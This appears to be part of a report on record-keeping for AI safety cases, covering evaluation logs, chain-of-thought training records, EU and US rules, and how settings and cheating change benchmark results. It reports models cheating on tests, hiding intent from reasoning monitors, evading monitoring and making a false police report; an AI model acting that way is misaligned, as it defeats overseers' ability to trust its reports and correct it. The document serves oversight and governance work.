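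If the system numbers an agent's events in order, gaps in the numbers show that events are missing. For example, a log that jumps from 199 to 220 is missing 20 events. Numbering alone does not show whether the end of the log is missing, because a log that stops at 199 looks complete. A closing entry with the total number of events solves this for runs that end normally. If a run crashes, investigators can compare the last number in the log with a count kept on another machine. The agent should not assign the numbers, because it could then omit an event without leaving a gap.

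Logs should be stored where the monitored agent cannot write to them. In practice, a collector outside the agent's environment receives each event and stores it under an account whose password or key the agent never holds. The developer should record who has permission to add, change or delete entries, and test that the agent's account has none of these permissions. This protects the log from later changes but does not guarantee that its contents are true. If the agent makes a false statement in its final message, the log will preserve it exactly, and investigators will need a second source, such as the network log, to find out that it was false.

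Retention periods should reflect how long problems take to surface. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and the company discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, according to Diario TI. A system that deleted its logs after 60 days would have destroyed the record by then. A sensible minimum is the life of the safety case plus enough time to investigate a late discovery. If privacy commitments require earlier deletion, the developer should record what it deleted, when, and which claims it can no longer check.

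The last item is a log of who read or changed the other logs. It should record reads as well as changes because an engineer who has seen the test transcripts may tune the monitor to them, and an agent that has read old alerts may learn what triggers one. The people whose access is recorded should not control this log, because an administrator who did could alter a transcript and then delete the record of the change.

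### Training records behind reasoning-based monitoring

Much of this monitoring relies on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if the model keeps writing down what it intends to do. If a grader used in reinforcement learning gives a lower score when the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can improve its score by continuing to cheat without mentioning it.

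OpenAI has observed this effect in its research, so when a training sample triggers its monitors, it leaves the score unchanged and keeps the sample in training. But this precaution covers only the monitors. An ordinary grader could still receive the reasoning by mistake, and testing the monitor might not reveal that the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning. A safety case that relies on written reasoning should therefore include a record of what each training grader received.

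Both Anthropic and OpenAI have found that they accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error did this in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate fault in the training of Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI's graders received the reasoning in part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of training runs. OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic detector and scanning past training,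 which it could not have done without the old records.

Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random examples of the exact input to the graders would probably have caught the larger Anthropic error. If 8 per cent of inputs contain reasoning, the chance that 100 random examples include at least one of them is 99.98 per cent. The chance falls to 78 per cent if 1.5 per cent of inputs contain reasoning, and to 1 per cent if only 0.01 per cent do. For rare faults, Redwood Research proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a training run and checks whether the score changes. Both methods require the developer to keep the exact text that the grader received.

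The record should also show when in training the exposure happened and which tasks it affected. A small exposure near the end of training may have an influence out of proportion to its share of episodes. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, so the record for a new model should list those older models and any exposure in their training.

Exposing a model's reasoning to graders does not prove that the model learned to hide anything. OpenAI reported that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. To check this, it retrained GPT-5.4 Instant but not GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is mainly about small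 effects. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree in 3 per cent of cases because their instructions differ slightly, which would be enough to hide a 1 per cent effect of seeing it.

Redwood Research gives an example of what the tests could miss. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected runs, and the grader marked it down only in those runs. That would be 15 training runs in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point). In a very large training programme, even this might teach the model to stop mentioning the desire. The size of the programme is commercially sensitive, so an outside reader cannot settle the question. OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. An assessor would need to see the number of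 affected runs and the reasoning in a sample of them.

Even a clean training record does not show that training left a model's private reasoning unchanged, because training on the model's visible answers can also change its reasoning, even if no grader ever reads it. Redwood Research thinks this effect could plausibly matter more than the small accidental exposure at OpenAI, and warns companies and activists against concentrating too much on the accidents. The importance of the training record also depends on how much a safety case relies on readable reasoning. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's risk report relied little on it, so the 8 per cent exposure did less damage to that report than it would to a safety case built on monitoring the reasoning.

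OpenAI acknowledges in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that in some tests the model evades reasoning-based monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra. When developers repeat a monitor's trial for a new model, they should therefore measure the monitor's recall with and without access to the model's reasoning. If recall is 90 per cent with the reasoning and 40 per cent without it, the safety case depends heavily on the training record. If the two figures are close, the monitor can work largely from the agent's actions, and gaps in the training record weaken the safety case less.

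## What laws, codes and company commitments require to be kept

Companies that build frontier models can choose whether to keep many of the records described so far. Laws and company policies mostly require a developer to report outcomes, such as a risk assessment or a decision to release a model, and less often to keep the transcripts, settings and logs behind them. A developer could comply with many of these rules and still be unable to show an assessor how it arrived at the 3 per cent figure in its safety case.

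The most detailed rules are European. The EU AI Act sets duties for "providers", the companies that put an AI system or model on the market, and for "deployers", the organisations that use a system in their work. Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In the United States, California was the first state to regulate frontier developers.

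| Rule | Who must keep what | For how long | Who may see it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems: automatic logs under their control | At least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request | Applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 18 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems: technical documentation, including test logs and signed test reports | Ten years after the system goes on the market | National authorities | Same dates |
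| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models: descriptions of testing and its results | No general period | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Applies since August 2, 2025 |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories: detailed descriptions of evaluations, key decisions | Ten years after the model goes on the market, five for incident data | AI Office, with summaries for the public | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
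| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers: the full text of any document they publish with redactions | Five years | The public sees only the redacted version | In force since January 1, 2026 |

### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

High-risk systems include software used in hiring, lending and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and supervise its operation.

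The Act lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database was searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to work out which events serve the purposes in Article 12. One hiring tool might log an applicant's data, the model version and the score, which would let an investigator examine a disputed rejection. If another tool logged only the score, the investigator could do very little.

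The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a test for this weakness. Staff pick one recent case and try to reconstruct it from their records within a set time, such as 72 hours. The file should contain a timestamped trail from input to final action, the version and settings in force, the origin of the main inputs, and the name of the person responsible and the checks made. If staff can't assemble it, the organisation has a gap to fix, though not necessarily a violation. The drill is not a legal duty, but a provider could run it before anyone enforces Article 12.

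The AI Act's minimum retention period of six months is short for serious investigations. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI disclosed on September 16, 2026 that one of its models had uploaded a file to the internet to cheat on a test in October 2025. The Act's logging rules did not apply to that test, but logs kept for only six months would have been gone by the time outsiders learned what to ask about. Article 19 also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so six months is not always enough.

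Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their own control. If a provider runs the model and a deployer runs the database it searches, each may hold only some of the relevant logs. An investigator needs both sets, and a shared case number or reliable timestamps to match them.

Providers must keep test logs and dated, signed test reports for ten years as part of the technical documentation, but they must keep operating logs for only at least six months. A regulator investigating a past harm five years after the system's release might therefore have the test records but no log of what the system did when the harm occurred.

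None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply later to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules than to other high-risk AI. A general-purpose model does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful. The 200 runs against practice networks would fall outside Articles 12 and 19 unless they were part of testing a high-risk system. Even then, the duty to keep them would come from the rules on technical documentation.

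### Standards for the contents of a log

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on logging and other subjects. Their joint AI committee has worked with the international bodies ISO and IEC on ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging. In 2025 the document reached the draft international standard stage, in which national standards bodies vote and comment.

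An engineer can use a draft standard to choose log fields, but the draft has no special legal effect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, the provider has to justify its own choice of what to log.

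### Test records of general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's most relevant duties for frontier developers are already in force. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, along with the evaluation results. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate them with recognised methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and keep track of serious incidents. For these models, Annex XI requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations.

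A provider could give a detailed description of the 50 practice networks, the 5 per cent threshold and the 3 per cent result without saving the transcripts. The Commission may ask for further information or evaluate the model itself, but it can't obtain a transcript that the provider has deleted. Article 53 doesn't set a general retention period. Article 54 partly addresses this for providers based outside the EU, because the representative they appoint in the EU must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years.

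The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice commits signatories to keeping detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures, and a record of the main decisions in their risk assessment. They also send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples may be whole agent transcripts.

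Five samples let an official see what a test looked like, but they seldom reveal a problem that affects few runs. In the earlier example, where the agent cheated in ten of 200 runs, five random transcripts would include a case of cheating only 23 per cent of the time. The official would need 51 transcripts to raise the chance to 95 per cent. The right to ask for more samples is therefore more useful than the first five, provided that the developer has kept the other transcripts.

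OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to cover both the European Code and California's law. The company promises to document why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. This resembles Srivastava's register of evidence with expiry dates, though OpenAI attaches the conditions to the whole justification and not to each test. OpenAI also says it decides before testing what level of performance may indicate that a model has reached a threshold. An assessor would need a dated record of that decision to confirm that it came before testing.

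OpenAI says it will check every six months whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. It will also update a report outside this schedule when it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents. A bug in a grader could also undermine that basis, though OpenAI does not list it.

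The framework sets no retention period for test records. In it, the company promises "detailed logging" for access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but says only that granting access through interfaces "may be monitored and logged". An assessor could hold the company only to the first statement.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law's main retention duty covers only the unredacted versions of documents that developers publish with redactions.

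A developer might write that its agent "broke into 3 per cent of practice networks built to resemble those of a named bank", then black out the bank's name before publication. SB 53 would require it to keep the unredacted sentence for five years. It could delete all 200 transcripts behind the figure the next day without breaching that duty, because they were never part of the document. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an investigator would have trouble proving the 3 per cent figure false without the transcripts.

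New York initially went much further. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the governor signed it on December 19, 2025, required large developers to record the tests and results behind their safety assessments in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. They had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this version took effect on March 19, 2026.

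Eight days later the state adopted a new version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It imposes duties on "frontier developers" and "large frontier developers", as California's law does. The replication duty probably disappeared when New York moved towards the Californian model, so summaries of the 2025 version are a poor guide to what developers must now keep.

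Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Developers that expect an audit have a reason to start keeping test records before the first one is due.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases are more specific about raw records than SB 53. OpenAI says developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines also recommend tamper-proof storage for agent transcripts from all reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal deployment, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

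The guidelines also require another employee to look for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimate the risk in a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If OpenAI keeps the dissent report and the response, an assessor can see which doubts the leaders knew about when they approved the run, which a signed approval alone wouldn't show.

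卜 adds that the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to read the safety case, and that auditors should get enough access to verify it. During an investigation, employees can request raw transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. Afterwards, the public gets the findings and planned improvements. Neither this account nor The Indian Express mentions how long OpenAI will keep the transcripts.

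The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI said they do not extend to internal or external deployment, The Indian Express reports. The storage rule is an exception that does apply to internal deployment, but it does not cover transcripts of customers' sessions. In November, OpenAI described broader safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with safety reviews as a model moves through these stages. To check a review's approval later, an assessor needs the version of the safety case that the reviewers read, the evidence available at the time, and any conditions they attached.

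Where a company makes a promise also affects how binding it is. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published safety framework, and OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document for California, so the state can seek penalties if OpenAI breaks a commitment in it. OpenAI says it is putting the September guidelines into practice, but they appeared in a blog post, so the promise of tamper-proof transcripts probably doesn't have the same legal force unless OpenAI moves it into the framework.

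Anthropic's main commitment is to publish Risk Reports, which are central to how it manages catastrophic risk under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 24, 2026. The reports appear every three to six months and cover the capabilities of its models, the ways they could cause harm, the safeguards and an overall judgement of the risk. In some circumstances, outside reviewers receive a version with few or no redactions. The reports explain the company's reasoning, which test scores alone do not, but the commitment to publish them does not oblige Anthropic to keep every transcript behind them.

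OpenAI also said in 2025 that it would add Safeguards Reports, which assess how well its protections work, to its existing Capabilities Reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In September 2026 it published a framework for disclosing cases where its models behaved in unintended ways. The framework has researchers report incidents to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. If OpenAI also kept the reports that leaders chose not to pursue, an assessor could judge whether the published cases were a fair selection. Help Net Security reported in August that the company was improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. This would help investigators, but it does not commit OpenAI to keeping the logs for any particular time.

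On November 30 OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity also depends on the text used and on how the software divides it into pieces, so two companies could compare their figures only if each kept the test text and the code and let someone else run them.

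### Keeping transcripts confidential

Developers have legitimate reasons not to show everyone their transcripts. A customer's session may contain medical details, an evaluation may reveal trade secrets, and a successful test of dangerous abilities may contain instructions for an attack. But confidentiality is usually a reason to restrict access to transcripts, and only some cases require deleting them.

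SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they must keep the full text. They must also describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Similarly, under the European Code, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, while the public may get only a summary.

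Article 78 of the AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, to ask only for data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. This addresses part of a developer's worry about handing over transcripts. But if the authority and the developer both delete their copies, later reviewers cannot check the authority's conclusion.

Privacy law can require logs to be deleted. Other EU and national law, particularly data protection law, can override Article 19 on how long logs are kept, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not allow companies to keep personal data longer than necessary. This matters much less for most capability tests, because an agent attacking an invented company's network has no real customers' data to reveal. A developer therefore has little basis for citing privacy as a reason to delete those 200 transcripts.

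Test transcripts with hazardous content are harder to store, because they make the archive worth stealing. SB 53 lets developers keep such material out of public documents, but it has no specific rules for storing test transcripts. A developer could protect them with encryption, approval by more than one person, and a log of access, all of which OpenAI already lists as measures for unreleased model weights. An assessor could then read the transcripts on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

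The Regulatory Review recommends controlled access, redaction or structured summaries, provided that the evidence stays traceable and verifiable. Some of these methods make a test easier to check than others. An assessor can usually still judge whether the agent broke its instructions if an engineer blacks out a customer's name, but has to trust the engineer if the transcript is replaced with the sentence "the agent complied". Controlled access to the original is better whenever the law permits the developer to keep it.

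A developer that has to delete a transcript can still keep some information that does not identify anyone. Suppose it deletes 10,000 customer sessions after 30 days. For each session, it could keep a random number, the monitor's version, whether the monitor examined the session, whether it raised an alert, and what staff decided. An assessor could use these entries years later to calculate the monitor's coverage and find periods when it was off. The assessor could not tell how many violations the monitor missed, because that would require reading the sessions. If the safety case depends on the monitor's recall in real use, the developer needs people to review a random sample of sessions before deleting them.

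## Experiments and re-analyses that show how settings change results

Keeping a full record of an evaluation takes time and storage, and is worthwhile only if settings and scoring rules can change a result enough to matter. Researchers have tested whether they can, either by running the same model on the same tasks with part of the test changed, or by rereading the logs or recalculating the scores of existing runs.

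Any score change attributed to a setting has to be compared with chance variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs by three models and two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of tasks in which agents fix bugs in real software. If a tester runs each task only once, the score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run, even with every setting unchanged. A gap of two or three points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that a setting matters.

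### Computing resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) examines the memory and processing power given to the agent's container. Anthropic had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard, and that up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of container errors. Terminal-Bench recommends resources for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded the recommendation, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short excesses.

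Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Across that range, container errors fell from 5.8 to 0.5 per cent and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1 per cent, but the change in success rate was within the range of chance because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. From three times the recommended resources to no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would leave about two points of the rise, which must have come from agents solving tasks in ways that the limit had ruled out. On one statistics task, for example, some models install a large collection of packages and run out of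 memory before they write any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and giving the agent five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Several Anthropic models showed an effect in the same direction, but the company has not rigorously tested models from other developers. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processing power and memory for each task, and it has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

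### What the harness lets the model remember

Changing what the model could remember shifted results far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and its score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's September 2026 results on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

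| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best-known figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best results from the two harnesses, but they were obtained at different levels of reasoning effort. The table shows that these settings interact, since reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by about 3 on the Provider Adapter. A tester who had used only the Provider Adapter might have concluded that reasoning effort hardly mattered and left it out of the record.

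The Provider Adapter differs from the Standard harness in more than one way, so the comparison cannot show how much preserved reasoning and compaction each contributed. An earlier OpenAI experiment has the same limitation. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI explains that the official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again on every turn. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but results for Astra from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also support this finding.

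Missing labels on these figures misled readers almost at once. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, still an eightfold increase.

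ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it now reports the Provider Adapter result as well. A safety case claiming that a model cannot do something should use the Provider Adapter result, because an attacker could turn on the same features.

### Scaffolds and task sets

Changing the scaffold sometimes matters less than this. In February, METR (2026) tested whether the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell outperform its own general-purpose ones by comparing the 50 per cent time horizons of agents using each. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

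METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and rates them before choosing one. METR then resampled its data many times to allow for chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, but neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result, whereas in cybersecurity tests cited by Kirgis and colleagues, success kept rising up to 50 million tokens. METR tested only two models and describes its adaptations of the commercial scaffolds as rough, so its result does not rule out larger effects elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an analysis by the research organisation Epoch in which better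 scaffolds improved results on SWE-bench by up to 20 per cent.

The choice of tasks affected METR's time horizon estimates more than the choice of harness did. METR (2026) reported on its move from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect. On the old tasks, two of five models scored significantly higher with Vivaria. GPT-4o's time horizon, for example, was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect. When METR ran three models on its new tasks with both harnesses, each model's two time horizons differed by no more than three minutes.

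METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected or removed some of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of these changes to the tasks and to chance. Because newer models tended to go up and older ones down, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 shortened from 109 to 89 days. Although no model had changed, a developer who had used the old trend to schedule new safeguards would have had to schedule them earlier.

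### Faulty tasks and graders

Kirgis and colleagues left the runs unchanged and used the logs of 13 models to check whether the benchmark, tau-Bench Airline, had scored them fairly. In this benchmark, an agent serves a simulated airline customer and must follow a written policy. Their measure of reliability, pass∧5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task in all five of five attempts. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on each attempt scores only 33 per cent.

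The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then read the full prompts, transcripts, final answers and answer keys to judge whether the agent deserved a pass, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Average pass∧5 was 20.8 per cent on the full set and 40.0 per cent on the 25 remaining tasks, so the original figure had understated reliability by nearly half.

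These averages imply a score of 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks. Removing tasks that nearly all agents fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the conclusion depends on the hand-checking. A separate team at Amazon had reviewed the same benchmark, and Kirgis and colleagues discovered its work only after finishing their own. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, including 20 that both considered faulty. This agreement supports the main finding well, but nine tasks remain in dispute. No one knows how the agents would score if the faulty tasks were repaired, so the average for all 50 could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent.

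The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in on tasks where the customer pressed for an exception to the policy, even though the two models had similar pass∧5 scores.

Kirgis and colleagues collect similar faults from other evaluations. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent. CORE-Bench accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which lowered Opus 4.5's score by 17 per cent. The research organisation Transluce improved results on a cybersecurity test by 10 per cent by installing missing software packages. All three faults made a model look weaker than it was, which is the more dangerous direction of error for a safety case based on inability. Kirgis and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate what can go wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how common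 such faults are.

### METR's curve and the treatment of cheating

A time horizon also depends on calculations that METR carries out after the runs have finished. METR fits a curve to each model's results, in which the probability of success on a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, p is one half.

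In March, METR (2026) explained a mistake in this calculation. Its software had included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task, so the horizon came out too high. Removing the penalty on March 3 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, without any new runs.

METR also tested other reasonable choices, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects a handful of long tasks that suited the model. When METR instead replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data contained more successes. This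 happened because the change allowed a steeper curve, which crossed 50 per cent earlier.

Most of the alternatives stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and analysis code, so anyone can repeat the calculation with different assumptions. A safety case that quotes one of these horizons should give the date of the analysis as well as the date of the test.

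The widest spread came from the treatment of cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with ReAct. The result depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
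|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 89 days, that equals more than a year of AI progress. Discarding the runs produced such a wide interval because it left no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR's task set contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It does not consider any of the three values robust.

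Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having found all the cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, METR's staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then decide which runs involved cheating. Any cheating they miss counts as a success and raises the horizon. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers who apply the same rule could still get different results.

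### Whether the shifts are large enough to change a decision

If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours (one working week), GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. METR judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI rather than on any of these values. This makes the records behind those other scores more important. METR discloses that OpenAI reviewed its post and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

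Smaller shifts can also matter when a result is close to a threshold. In the invented test, the agent succeeded in six of 200 runs, or 3 per cent, and the developer had set a threshold of 5 per cent. If half of the practice networks were too faulty for any agent to break into, as with half the tasks in tau-Bench Airline, the fair result would be six successes in 100 runs, or 6 per cent. Container errors at Anthropic's strict-limit rate would affect about 12 of the 200 runs. If four of those would otherwise have succeeded, the corrected rate would reach 5 per cent and the claim would fail.

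These calculations show that a decision could change, but none of the studies documents one that did. The shifts are also hard to rank precisely, because the researchers used different models, tasks and units. The largest came from the model's memory and the treatment of cheating, while computing resources usually moved scores by no more than chance alone can. Developers also need to know which of these effects an assessor can correct later:

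| What changed | Size of the shift | Can an assessor correct for it from saved records? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | 1.5 to 6 points | No, the agent has to run again |
| Memory between requests | 36 to 80 points | No, the agent has to run again |
| Faulty tasks | 20.8% to 40.0% | Partly, by excluding those tasks |
| Penalty in the curve | Up to 20% of the horizon | Yes, with the scores and the code |
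| Treatment of cheating | 11.3 to over 270 hours | Yes, if the record marks each case |

For the first two rows, a missing entry in the configuration record does lasting damage if the model is no longer available.

### The shortage of experiments on monitors

Nearly all of this evidence concerns capability scores. For monitors, such comparisons are rare. METR found that an Anthropic monitor flagged far fewer actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but this finding comes from a single incident.

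In the other studies, the language models that checked tau-Bench Airline most resemble monitors, since they also read transcripts to look for problems. Judged against the researchers' own verdicts, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. About two thirds of GPT-5's flags were correct, but only because half the tasks were faulty. If 1 per cent had been faulty and its error rates had stayed the same, about 2 per cent of its flags would have been correct. The share of a monitor's flags that are correct can therefore be much higher in a trial with many planted violations than in daily use.

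Experiments on monitors should be cheaper than experiments on agents, because they can reuse saved transcripts instead of running the agent again. A developer could take 200 transcripts with known violations and run the same monitor on them twice, once with the full text and once after removing the oldest messages, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness does. If recall fell from 90 to 60 per cent, the safety case should state how much text the monitor receives alongside its recall. The developer could use the same transcripts to test changes to the alert threshold and the monitor's instructions.

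## Studies of how complete existing records are

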